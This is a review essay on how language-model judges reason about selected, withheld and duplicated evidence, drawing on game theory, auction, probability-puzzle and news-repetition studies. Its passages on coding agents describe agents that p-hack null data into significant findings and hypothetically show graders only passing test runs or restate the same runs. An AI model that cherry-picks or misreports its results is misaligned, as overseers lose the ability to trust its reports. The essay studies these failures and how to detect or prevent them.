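*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) made language models act as the court in criminal trials from the records of London's Old Bailey. The models saw the evidence in three rounds, with the items most favourable to one side first, and gave a belief and a verdict after each round. With no instructions on how to update their beliefs, the larger models roughly followed Bayes' rule, while the smaller models did worse. The larger models changed their beliefs more when the evidence was stronger, and the order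 of the evidence mattered only partly. In a subset of trials with nearly independent evidence, their beliefs correlated moderately with the calculated ones.

This is useful evidence that models can weigh the information they are given. But the calculated beliefs were based only on the visible evidence, so a naive receiver would match them just as well as a sceptical one. Also, the prosecution could only delay evidence, since the court eventually saw all of it.

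*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used a single small model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the receiver, and other models tried to shift its opinions on controversial claims. Forty-five people reviewed 149 transcripts and found that its opinions generally moved in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. The experiment tested the senders' skill and does not show whether the receiver allowed for arguments they had withheld. Lin and colleagues instead used models to calculate how a game should end, and OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 reliably solved standard problems with known answers. If judges fail to infer anything from silence, inability to do the mathematics is therefore probably not the whole reason, at least for models of this kind.

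Results on cheap talk point to a similar gap between what models can do and what they do unprompted. In Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), *Truthful AI Advisors*, the sender knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the receiver to settle on a somewhat higher one. If the sender wants the answer to be 0.12 too high, in theory it can credibly convey only which of two intervals the number is in, below 0.26 or above it. Language models in the sender's role usually stated the true number plus their own bias, which is easy to see through. When told how many intervals the theory allows, reasoning models named a correct interval in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages, while the other models did so in at most 0.5 per cent.

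The receiver in that study was a statistical procedure that could learn from the data that a message of 0.62 meant 0.50. It is still unknown whether a language model would make this correction or accept 0.62 as stated.

Models can be suspicious of what other agents tell them. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes a game in which one agent knows which room is deadly and the others have to decide whether to heed its warnings. In the 79 runs where the informed agent was honest, Claude Opus 5 voiced doubt about the warnings in 84 per cent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 65 per cent. Agents that voiced doubt entered the deadly room more often than the rest (44 against 21 per cent). The difference was larger for some models, such as Claude Sonnet 5 (75 against 10 per cent).

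Some of this doubt was reasonable, because the agents learned only in a separate variant of the game that one of them knew where the danger was. The link between doubt and bad outcomes is also only a correlation. Still, the result is a reason not to treat scepticism as a single trait, since a judge can doubt what it reads without questioning what was left out. These models distrusted true statements that they could not check. Similarly, the MixTalk receivers departed from about half of what senders claimed but hardly marked down what senders omitted.

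Models can also infer things about a sender from the wording of its messages. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) used The Chameleon, a party game in which all players but one know a secret word and give hints about it. Models identified the uninformed player with some success, and that player could often work out the word. In both cases, the models relied on hints they had been given and did not have to interpret a missing one.

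### The winner's curse

Silence is one case of a more general problem, in which you can infer something from an event because of what the people who caused it knew. Suppose a buyer bids for a company whose value only the owner knows. The company is equally likely to be worth any amount from 1.5 to 6 to the owner, and is worth 50% more to the buyer. The owner accepts any bid that at least matches the company's value to the owner. If the buyer bids 3, the owner accepts only when that value is 3 or less. The average value to the owner is then 2.25 rather than 3.75, and a buyer who overlooks this will pay too much.

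*Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) works out the bids for three versions of this game:

| Value to the owner | Rational bid | Bid that ignores what acceptance reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 6 | 3.00 | 3.56 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 1 to 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In the second version, the mistake makes the buyer bid too little, so an experimenter can distinguish it from a general tendency to overbid. In the first two versions, people's bids were close to those in the right-hand column or even further from the rational bid. Presenting a simplified form of the game as an explicit choice between lotteries removed most of the overbidding. So part of the difficulty is imagining the cases separately, rather than guessing what an opponent will do.

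The best evidence on language models comes from auctions. When an item is worth the same to every bidder but each has only a rough estimate of its value, the highest bidder has usually overestimated it. A sensible bidder allows for this in advance, and one who doesn't suffers the *winner's curse*. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with people in several kinds of auction. The curse was stronger in all five models, as in people, when winners paid their own bid than when they paid the second-highest.

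One of the five, the reasoning model GPT-5-mini, bid almost exactly as theory prescribes when each bidder knew its own value for the item. It still showed the human pattern in the other auctions, which suggests that drawing conclusions from winning is a separate difficulty. But the finding concerns the order of two auction types, not the size of the error. Bidders also have to decide how far below their estimate to bid, and mistakes in that decision would affect the same figures. The auctions make it more plausible that models neglect what silence implies, but they don't provide a value for χ.

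### How to measure a model's naive share

There appears to be no published estimate of χ for any language model. Getting one would not be hard. The experimenter runs the game with numbers from 1 to 5, tells the model that the sender knows the number and chose to say nothing, and asks for a guess. Solving the formula for χ gives

χ = (g − E[quality | withheld]) / (μ − E[quality | withheld])

If senders hide their 1s and 2s and the model guesses 2, its naive share is (2 − 1.5) / (3 − 1.5), or one third.

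This figure could be misleading if the model misjudges the senders. A receiver that believes senders also hide their 3s will also guess 2, even though it fully accounts for what silence implies. The experimenter should ask the model to estimate how often senders hide each number. A second version of the task could state the senders' rule. If the model then answers correctly, its earlier error came from mispredicting the senders. If it still guesses too high, it cannot or does not apply the rule.

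The model also needs to be tested on cases where low guesses are wrong, just as a detection rate needs to be reported with a false-alarm rate. In each case in the following table, the model is given the rule that produced the silence.

| Why the sender is silent | Correct guess |
|---|---|
| It wants a high guess and hides 1s and 2s | 1.5 |
| A computer deleted messages at random | 3 |
| Half the senders don't know their number, and the others hide 1s and 2s | 2.57 |
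| It wants a low guess and hides 4s and 5s | 4.5 |

A model that ignores silence would answer 3 every time and be right only in the second case. A model that has only learned to treat silence as bad news would do well in the first case and badly in the last. This matters because disclosure games are a textbook subject, and a model may recite the theory of unraveling when it recognises one. The experimenter could guard against this by presenting the same problem as a grading task in which an agent can choose whether to attach its test results.

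*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models often fail to choose the best action even when it follows from beliefs they report. A judge might estimate correctly that a silent agent's work is poor and accept it anyway, so the experiment should record both the estimate and the decision. It should also keep the individual estimates. A model that estimates 2.4 every time has the same average as one that estimates 3 in six runs out of ten and 1.5 in the other four, but the second model sometimes interprets silence perfectly and might need only a reminder.

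An experimenter could check the method by telling a model to behave as though χ were 0.5 and seeing whether the estimate comes out near that value. Cheng and colleagues gave models a similar instruction, to mix a Bayesian belief with a fixed reference belief in the same way that the formula for g mixes two averages, and large models could follow it approximately.

Experiments could also vary the sender's reputation. *When Public Signals Backfire* (Chen and Jin, 2026) studies partly naive receivers who also see a public signal related to what the sender knows. In its laboratory experiment, senders disclosed less when the signal was favourable, and receivers' guesses after a sender stayed silent rose towards the signal. For a language-model judge, the equivalent would be knowing that the agent comes from a well-regarded model. If the judge relies on that reputation when an agent leaves something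 out, the best-regarded agents would have the least reason to report their failures.

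## Reasoning about how a sample was selected

A judge that knows how a sender chose its evidence doesn't have to guess what the sender wanted. Suppose the grader sees logs of five passing runs, and the repaired program passes either 90 or 30 per cent of its runs. The agent's rule for choosing the logs determines how strongly they favour the higher rate.

| The agent's rule | Chance of these logs at 0.9 | Chance at 0.3 | Likelihood ratio |
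|---|---|---|---|
| Show five runs chosen at random | 0.59 | 0.0024 | 243 |
| Pick five passes out of 20 runs | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.3 |
| Keep running until there are five passes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Show every pass among 20 runs | 9 × 10⁻¹² | 0.18 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Under random choice, each pass is three times as likely at the higher rate, so five passes are 3⁵, or 243, times as likely. A grader that started with even odds would assign a probability of 99.6 per cent to the higher rate. Under the second rule it should assign only 57 per cent, because even a program that usually fails will produce at least five passes in 20 runs about three quarters of the time. Under the third rule the logs provide no evidence about the pass rate. Under the fourth rule the lack of a sixth log means that the other 15 runs failed, so the odds are about 20 billion to one in favour of the lower rate.

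The general rule is to weigh the probability of being shown the data, and not only the probability that the data would occur:

P(θ | shown) ∝ P(θ) × the sum over d of P(d | θ) × P(shown | d)

Here θ is the pass rate, d is any complete set of results the agent could have obtained, and P(shown | d) is the selection rule. Naive inference omits P(shown | d) and treats the visible runs as the complete set.

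Hidden runs matter only when the results influence which runs are reported. If, before starting, the agent had decided to report runs 1 to 5 out of 20, the ratio would still be 243. When the agent picks five passes after seeing the results, the ratio depends on the total number of runs. It is 6.7 for ten runs, 1.3 for 20 and almost exactly 1 for 50.

Selection can also make evidence stronger. Suppose a learner sees the numbers 10, 20 and 30 and has to decide whether the rule is "whole numbers up to 100" or "multiples of ten up to 100". If someone picked the numbers without regard to the rule and then confirmed that they fit, the numbers support both answers equally. If someone drew them at random from the numbers that fit, they support multiples of ten by 1,000 to 1, because that set is ten times smaller and there were three draws. A teacher who wants the learner to find the multiples-of-ten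 rule has a clear reason to choose such examples. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) formally models such a teacher as favouring sets of examples from which a simple learner would recover the right pattern. A judge that always discounted chosen examples would therefore give too little weight to evidence from a helpful sender.

### The metacognitive-myopia argument

Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, offer a theory of why language models might neglect how a sample was selected. They borrow the idea of metacognitive myopia from the psychologist Klaus Fiedler, who used it to describe people who use the information in front of them accurately but are naive about its history and validity.

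Scholten and colleagues start from the premise that language models are very good at learning statistical patterns. But the text the models learn from is a biased sample of the world, and so is the information that a prompt calls up. An accurate learner will reproduce the bias unless it can tell where the sample came from and adjust for it. Scholten and colleagues call these two functions *monitoring* and *control*, and they hold that language models lack both. On this view, a model can reach a biased answer by processing a biased sample well, without any faulty reasoning.

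They predict five symptoms:

- using information from sources that are known to be invalid
- giving weight to mere repetition
- neglecting base rates, meaning how common things are in the whole population that a sample came from
- preferring whatever appears most often
- confusing patterns at different levels of grouping, as in Simpson's paradox, where a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined

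The third is closest to the grader's problem. Programming forums, for example, mostly preserve replies from people who had an answer. People who read a question and had no idea posted nothing, so a model trained on the forums seldom encounters "I don't know" as a reply to a hard question. The prompt can also select the sample. If people have written twice as much praise and twice as much criticism of the governing party as of the opposition, a request for each party's advantages will make the governing party look better, and a request for their disadvantages will make it look worse.

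Scholten and colleagues regard the first three symptoms as well documented and the last two as largely untested predictions. The party example is hypothetical, as are their illustrations of repetition and Simpson's paradox. Much of the evidence they cite for the documented symptoms consists of biased outputs, such as models associating "he" with prestigious professions three to six times as often as "she". These findings fit the theory, but also the simpler explanation that models copy biased text. Scholten and colleagues consider that explanation insufficient because it doesn't predict which biases will appear. Their objection supports having a theory, but it doesn't test the one they propose.

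The evidence also mainly concerns what models absorbed in training. A model cannot look up which forum users stayed silent, but a grader has the five logs in its input and can reason about how they were selected. A model might therefore fail to account for selection in its training data and still handle it well in a report. Existing experiments test this in several ways.

### Altered Monty Hall problems

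The best-known puzzle about selection is the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't hide it and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Suppose the contestant picked door 1 and the host opened door 3. If the car is behind door 1, the host had a one in two chance of opening door 3, since he could also have opened door 2. If the car is behind door 2, he had to open door 3. The car is therefore twice as likely to be behind door 2 as door 1, and switching wins two times in three.

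Switching no longer helps if the host opened the door by chance, even though the contestant sees the same thing as before. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024) works through a variant by Jeffrey Rosenthal in which the host slips on a banana peel and pushes a door open. *Likelihood-based solution to the Monty Hall puzzle and a related 3-prisoner paradox* (2020) makes the same point with a host who has forgotten where the car is. In both cases, door 3 was equally likely to be opened and reveal no car whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2.

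Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, gave language models a version of the Monty Hall problem in which switching is a mistake. Two doors hide sheep and one hides a car, but the contestant wants one particular sheep, for which a billionaire will pay a fortune. The host doesn't know this sheep is special. From the other two doors, he picks at random among those that hide a sheep, and the door he opens reveals the ordinary one. If the contestant's door hides the special sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, he had a one in two chance of revealing it. If it hides the ordinary sheep, he couldn't have revealed it.

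| How the door came to open | Chance that switching wins | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| The host knows where the car is and avoids it | 2/3 | Switch |
| The host opens a door by accident | 1/2 | Makes no difference |
| The host avoids the car, but the contestant wants the special sheep | 1/3 | Stay |

Several models answered "switch" to the third version. Avena and colleagues suggest that these models retrieved the famous solution instead of working through the altered problem. They don't report how many models gave this answer.

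The puzzle was one of 20 counterintuitive probability problems in the study, which also included 50 ordinary textbook exercises. Avena and colleagues tested eight models, including ChatGPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, and asked every question four times. Average accuracy was 0.96 on the textbook exercises and 0.59 on the counterintuitive problems. Models generally did better on the counterintuitive problems with reasoning, and ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning scored highest, at 0.84. These problems include many traps other than selection, so the 0.59 average does not measure selection neglect. The study had no human participants, who might have found the problems even harder.

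Models may solve well-known paradoxes partly by recall. Nearly all scores were close to perfect on the usual wording, but performance fell by more than 20 per cent on average when Avena and colleagues changed the story and kept the mathematical structure. The fall may understate the models' reliance on recall, because some of the stronger ones recognised the original puzzle despite the changes. Solving the classic Monty Hall problem is therefore little evidence that a judge would consider the agent's choice of logs.

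Judges may also read the sender's argument for the selected evidence. Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer to each prompt as the user's opinion, which lowered accuracy by 11 per cent relative to the original score. A wrong answer with a deliberately fallacious justification lowered it by 7 per cent. When the justification came from another model that had got the problem wrong, accuracy fell by 34 per cent, and step-by-step reasoning gave no clear protection. If this carries over to judging, an agent's confident explanation of its five passing runs could mislead a judge more than the choice of runs alone.

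### Survivors and common effects

*Survivorship bias* is the mistake of studying only the cases that passed some filter. The standard example is the statistician Abraham Wald's work on Second World War bombers. Damage on the planes that came back showed where a plane could be hit and still return, so the armour belonged on the parts where those planes had little damage.

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is an interactive version with drones. An agent distributes protection among seven components, such as the engine, wings and antenna, to help as many drones as possible survive. It starts with historical records of surviving drones. It can then send out 200 of its own in up to ten batches, but it sees damage only on the drones that come back. Finally, it submits a design, which the game tests on 1,000 drones.

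In one family of scenarios, storms destroy antennas, and a working antenna lets the enemy detect a drone. Surviving drones therefore tend to have broken antennas. An agent that responds by strengthening the antennas makes its drones easier to detect.

Across 30 models, removing the selection from the records raised survival:

| Mode | Records with selection | Records without selection |
|---|---|---|
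| Agent working over several rounds | 63.8% | 72.5% |
| Single answer from all the data | 65.4% | 72.6% |

The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 68.0 per cent, while the best possible designs reach 78 to 85 per cent, depending on the scenario. Leaving the initial design unchanged gave 49.0 per cent. More reasoning didn't consistently help. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8 per cent at its standard reasoning setting, 67.8 per cent at the high setting and 65.4 per cent at the highest.

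The difference of seven to nine points shows that selected records lowered scores, but neglecting how the records were selected may not explain all of it. Selected records may contain less useful information, so even a perfect reasoner with only 200 test drones might score lower. People did not play the game, so there is no human score for comparison.

The agents' written explanations reveal more about their reasoning than their designs do, since an agent can find a good design by trial and error, or leave the antenna alone because it remembers Wald. Only 5 to 7 per cent of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning. Three language models scored the sessions, and they agreed only moderately on the causal criteria. The designs give some independent support for the low scores. In nearly 10 per cent of sessions on the antenna scenarios, the agent tried the right low level of antenna protection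 and then submitted a much higher one. In one Claude Opus 4.5 session, the agent abandoned the right setting after 70 per cent of its drones had survived with it.

An accident in the study suggests that a warning might help. Early on, the software leaked the scenarios' internal names to the agents, and some of these names contained the word "trap". In trials where agents repeated the leaked name in their reports, survival was 18.5 points higher on average than after Chen and colleagues removed the names. This resembles the effect of Enke's one-line hint on people. But one model reached 94 per cent with the leak, well above the rate for what was supposed to be the best possible design, so the leak may have revealed more than the need for caution.

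*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests for survivorship bias directly. It asks a model to rate how important a trait is for telling good cases from bad ones, when the trait is almost equally common in both. For example, a model would show survivorship bias if it were told that 90 per cent of successful firms had a written strategy and rated this as important without accounting for the failed firms.

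Filters can also create correlations between unrelated things. Suppose a script keeps the log of any run that was fast or passed. All the slow runs in the logs will then have passed, while some of the fast ones failed, so slow runs will look more reliable even if speed and success are unrelated. This is *Berkson's paradox*. It comes from filtering on a *collider*, a common effect of two causes (here, whether the log is kept). *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) includes five datasets of this kind and scores models on whether they recognise the problem and correct for it.

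Language models seem to reason well about colliders when told the causal structure. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) asked more than 20 models 11 questions about two independent causes of one effect. In an earlier experiment, 48 students had answered the same questions. Once the effect has occurred, learning that one cause was present should make the other less likely, which is called *explaining away*. For example, if a test passed but the bug's trigger never arose in that run, the pass is weaker evidence that the fix worked. When the effect had occurred, the students' judged probability of one cause was only about 0.1 lower if the other was present than if it was absent. The difference was typically much larger for the models. Most models also correctly treated the causes as independent when they knew nothing about the effect, which the students often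 failed to do.

Most of the models allowed less than the students did for causes that the question had not mentioned. The way a sample was selected very often goes unmentioned too. The experiment concerned the causes of an event, not samples, so the connection is only suggestive, but a judge could apply stated rules well and still miss unstated ones.

### A missing experiment

There is little direct evidence on judges. None of these studies gives a language model a selected sample, states the selection rule and measures how much the model's estimate changes. The altered Monty Hall problem comes closest to using a stated rule, but it is one puzzle with no published count. The drone game combines reading selected records with designing experiments, and the collider questions include no sample.

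The experiment could use the opening example. A judge would see the same five logs with each of the four rules in the first table and give the probability that the program passes 90 per cent of its runs. Starting from even odds, the correct answers are 99.6 per cent, 57 per cent, 50 per cent and practically zero. A judge that distrusts all partial evidence would get the first answer wrong, and one that has only learned to move towards 50 per cent would get the last one wrong.

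A second version of the prompt would omit the selection rule and ask what further information is needed for a decision. This would test whether the judge's response mentions selection without a cue. Enke's number task could provide a human comparison for the version that states the rule, since its participants also knew the rule. The experimenter would need new numbers and a new story, in case the original task was in a model's training data.

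### Reporting the best of many analyses

Statistical tests raise the same problem when an analyst tries many and reports the best. A result usually counts as statistically significant if its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme when there is no real effect, is 0.05 or lower. An analyst who runs 15 independent tests on data with no effects has a 54 per cent chance of at least one significant result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes *p-hacking* as trying reasonable analyses in sequence until one gives a significant result, and reporting only that one. *Publication bias* has the same effect across studies if journals print mainly significant results.

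Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested coding agents as senders of such results. They gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54 and 98 per cent of the time, whereas a single test, honestly reported, would be significant 5 per cent of the time. The rate was 54 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 88 per cent for GPT-6.1-Sol.

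The agents corrected for the number of tests, but this was not enough because they had chosen the set of analyses to correct for after looking at the data. GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search in a study of immigration and support for welfare, but it still selected its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. On data from a famous study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was almost twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time.

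The remedy that Gunsilius and colleagues propose is the rule from the start of this section in another form. They reset the agent and run it again on many subsamples of the data, and record how often it picks the same analysis. This gives a *selection multiplier*:

λ = P(analysis selected | result at least as favourable) / P(analysis selected)

If there is no effect, a p-value of 0.03 or lower occurs 3 per cent of the time. Among the results that the agent chooses to report, the rate is 3 per cent times the multiplier λ, by Bayes' rule. If λ is 2, a reported p-value of 0.03 is corrected to 0.06 and is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5 per cent.

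The method does not need a theory of how the agent searches, but it requires access to the agent, the original prompt and the data, and money for repeated runs. The agent must also behave consistently across runs. A judge that receives only the final paper cannot calculate λ, and the experiment did not test whether a judge would request it or give the finding a lower score.

Preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before seeing the data, is the traditional safeguard. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* points out that it offers little protection when the data come from a language model that anyone can query immediately and repeatedly, because a researcher could find the best analysis first and register it afterwards. The paper therefore proposes registering the analysis for a model that has not yet been released.

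### When the output cannot reveal the selection

An auditor may be unable to detect that a sender selected its evidence, even when the sender has stated a rule for choosing it. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) shows this for explanations of automated decisions. A *counterfactual explanation* tells people what change would have led to a different decision, such as "with €10,000 more income you would have got the loan". A decision usually has many true counterfactual explanations. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it doesn't rank first under the provider's actual rule.

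In their example, a bank's model rejects a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Two of the changes that would have led to approval are these:

| Change | Features changed | Distance from her application |
|---|---|---|
| €3,000 more income, and male | 2 | 1.044 |
| €1,000 more income, a permanent job, and one year older | 3 | 1.025 |

If the bank's rule is to change as few features as possible, it should give her the first explanation, which reveals that gender affected the decision. The bank would rather give the second. It can do so by claiming that its rule was to minimise distance, counting a change of gender or contract as 1 and measuring changes in income and age as fractions of their range. Distance is a standard and reasonable criterion. An auditor who checks the second explanation against the stated rule will find that it fits the rule best, because the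 bank chose the rule after seeing the results.

Hinns and colleagues considered auditors who see only the explanation, auditors who know part of the procedure and auditors with full access to it. All three groups had very limited ability to detect cherry-picking. In the experiments, legitimate choices of method and settings often changed the usual measures of quality more than cherry-picking did, so cherry-picked explanations looked statistically the same as honest ones. Reproducing the bank's explanation would not help either, because a cherry-picked explanation is still true. Similarly, a grader that reruns the agent's five passing tests with the same random seeds will get five passes again and learn nothing about the other fifteen.

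Replaying a coding agent can reveal its selection because the agent is a program that makes the choice again each time. Gunsilius and colleagues assume that nobody changed the prompt in response to the results. If a person tried several prompts and kept the one with the best outcome, replaying the agent with that prompt would not reveal the person's choice. Hinns and colleagues therefore put more trust in standard procedures and limits on the provider's choices than in detecting cherry-picking afterwards. For the coding agent, that could mean a test script outside its control that fixes the number of runs in advance and records every result.

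## Repeated evidence and judges that err together

A script that records every run stops the coding agent from hiding failures, but the agent can still report the same runs several times. It might describe the same five passes in its final report, in the commit message and in a note to the user. The grader would then have three documents supporting the repair, all based on the same set of runs. Similarly, an engineer might treat approvals from five models as five independent opinions, but if the models share the same weaknesses, the later approvals add very little.

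### What a copy is worth

The probability of receiving two reports, s₁ and s₂, is

P(s₁, s₂ | θ) = P(s₁ | θ) × P(s₂ | s₁, θ)

where θ is again the state of the world. If the sources work independently, the last term is simply P(s₂ | θ), and a receiver can multiply the likelihood ratios of the two reports. If the second report copies the first whatever the truth is, the last term equals 1 under every θ, and the copy adds nothing.

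Suppose each of two sources is right 80 per cent of the time, so that one report multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Source A reports that the repair works, two other documents repeat A, and source B reports that the repair fails. If the odds start even, the two sources cancel out and the correct probability that the repair works is 50 per cent. A receiver who treats all four documents as independent multiplies by 4 three times and divides by 4 once, which gives odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94 per cent.

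Reports can also be partly dependent, as when two people read the same log and each makes some mistakes of their own. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, constructed such cases with exact answers. A hidden state is 0 or 1, and two sources each form a reading of it. Each source then issues three reports, and each report may garble the reading at random. Each report is right 65 per cent of the time, and δ is the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source.

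| δ | Worth of three agreeing reports from one source, in independent reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

The usual advice to count each source once is therefore exactly right only when δ is 1. At lower values it throws evidence away.

### How models treat repetition

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed four judges news reports about invented people, so that no model could check the claims against memory, and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the percentage of 80 false claims that each judge accepted. The judges accepted true claims at nearly the same rates, as expected, because nothing in the prompts distinguished true claims from false ones.

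| Judge | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three wordings, three outlets | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 0 | 34 | 74 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 62 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 61 | 100 | 0 |

If copies had no effect, the two columns for unlabelled copies would match the first. A small rise might be reasonable, because an editor who reprints a story may have checked it, but that cannot justify a jump from 6 to 71 per cent. Llama responded only when the copies came from different outlets, while phi4 responded to repetition as well. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any single report, so copies could do little to raise its acceptance rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64 to 76 per cent was not statistically significant, but the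 model accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings.

More copies did not always persuade the models more. With ten copies, acceptance fell to 44 per cent for Llama and 50 per cent for phi4. Identical text also persuaded phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro less when it was attributed to Reuters, AP and BBC News than when it was attributed to invented outlets, possibly because three rival organisations rarely print the same words.

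Rewording also matters in retrieval, where a system searches for documents and a model answers from them. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 1,635 controversial yes/no questions and about 15,000 web documents that argue for one side or the other. Four models answered each question without documents and then saw material that opposed their answer. Distinct documents reversed the answer in 63 to 68 per cent of cases, and paraphrases of a single document did so in 70 to 77 per cent. Among the answers that changed, the reversal took an average of 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 distinct documents. The average may be higher for paraphrases because they eventually reversed some answers that were harder to change. The results show that models give substantial weight to reworded repeats, but not whether one paraphrase counts for more than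 one new document.

Models differ a great deal in how they respond to repetition. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), which simulated social media, repetition raised Qwen2.5-7B's truth ratings by about one point and had no significant effect on GPT-5-nano's. Kawada and Kellis (2026) report in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* that most models strongly discount exact repetitions.

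Larger models can also distinguish a new speaker from new evidence when the prompt states explicitly where each report came from. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote 500 scenarios in which messengers relay records made by original observers, and measured how often a change in the reports altered a model's choice between two conflicting accounts. Qwen3.5-27B's choices shifted by 2.0 percentage points when a report was repeated, by 5.7 points when a second messenger relayed the same record, and by 58.7 points when the second messenger relayed a separate record. A separate record shifted choices by 75.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 42.3 points for GPT-6 Sol.

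In another part of the study, however, which also varied the observers' track records and the quality of their evidence, independence moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points. A model may therefore use information about shared origins in one setting, while other considerations override it in another. These scenarios have no single correct answer, so the shifts measure sensitivity rather than accuracy.

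### Knowing about a shared source and using it

A model may identify two documents as sharing a source and still count them twice. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, using publications from medical trials. In one case, the claim was that the drug erenumab reduces migraine. The first document was the main report of a trial called STRIVE, and the candidate additions were a later analysis of STRIVE and the main report of ARISE, a separate trial.

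When asked which addition came from an independent study, GPT-5.5 chose correctly in all ten attempts. But when it assessed the claim in separate sessions with one addition at a time, it marked the later STRIVE analysis as independent corroboration all five times. The same happened in the other two cases of this type. It did not mistake an exact repeat for independent evidence in any of 45 attempts, which suggests that it errs when a repeated source looks new. Enke and Zimmermann found a similar gap in people between having an ability and using it.

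The study is small, because the repeated attempts used identical inputs and the main result comes from three selected cases. It also relies on a yes/no field in the model's answer. A wrong entry there misstates how many studies support the claim but does not show how much the model's confidence rose.

Krishna and colleagues showed models which documents shared a source by grouping them by trial, and instructed the models to combine evidence trial by trial. In two further cases, this reduced GPT-5.5's error from four in five attempts to none, and the model still credited the independent trial. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, still made the error every time.

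In Metales and colleagues' experiment, the note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story had similarly uneven effects. It did not significantly change the results for Llama and phi4. Three reprints are worth one report, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate should have fallen to about 64 per cent, but it fell to zero, with even the true claims rejected. The model apparently treated the note as a warning that something was wrong with the story. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that repeating a less credible source could reverse a model's preference for the more credible one. Telling the model that repetition should not matter weakened the effect but did not fully restore the original preference.

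Shao and colleagues' cases show why an instruction can do harm even when a model follows it perfectly. The researchers gave 2,976 cases to Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, and stated the degree of dependence, δ, in each prompt. Without further instructions, the models allowed for dependence, but too little. As δ rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the weight on three agreeing reports should fall by 0.43. It fell by 0.26 on average, but would not have fallen at all if the models had ignored dependence.

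The researchers then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. When δ was 0, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol followed this instruction in all 744 cases, and the mean squared distance between their answers and the correct probabilities rose by 0.044. Applying the rule exactly would produce almost exactly this much error, so their earlier answers must have been close to perfect. The same instruction increased Haiku's error by about 0.030 when δ was 0 and reduced it by about 0.030 when δ was 1. Whether an engineer should give such an instruction therefore depends on how dependent the reports are and on what the model does without it.

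Another approach is to remove the copies before the judge reads anything. Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of news in which a judge saw only one report from each group of detected copies. This reduced the share of copied falsehoods that the four judges accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of truths they accepted by at most 4.2 points. However, the method depends on finding the copies. Comparing wording linked 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of 600 versions that language models had rewritten. Comparing names and figures caught 81 to 91 per cent of those rewrites, but only 17 per cent of the cases in which journalists had written their own articles from a shared source, such as a press release. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, likewise found that a method for removing duplicates responded strongly to how reports were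 expressed and barely to where their evidence came from.

For the coding agent, grouping claims by identifier would be more dependable than grouping them by similarity. If every claim in the report, the commit message and the note includes the number of the test run it is based on, a simple program can group the claims without interpreting their wording.

### How many votes a panel is worth

An engineer who doesn't trust a single judge may ask several models, or ask one model several times, and average the verdicts. If each vote has variance v and each pair of votes has error correlation ρ, the average of n votes has variance v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. An average of m independent votes has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

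effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

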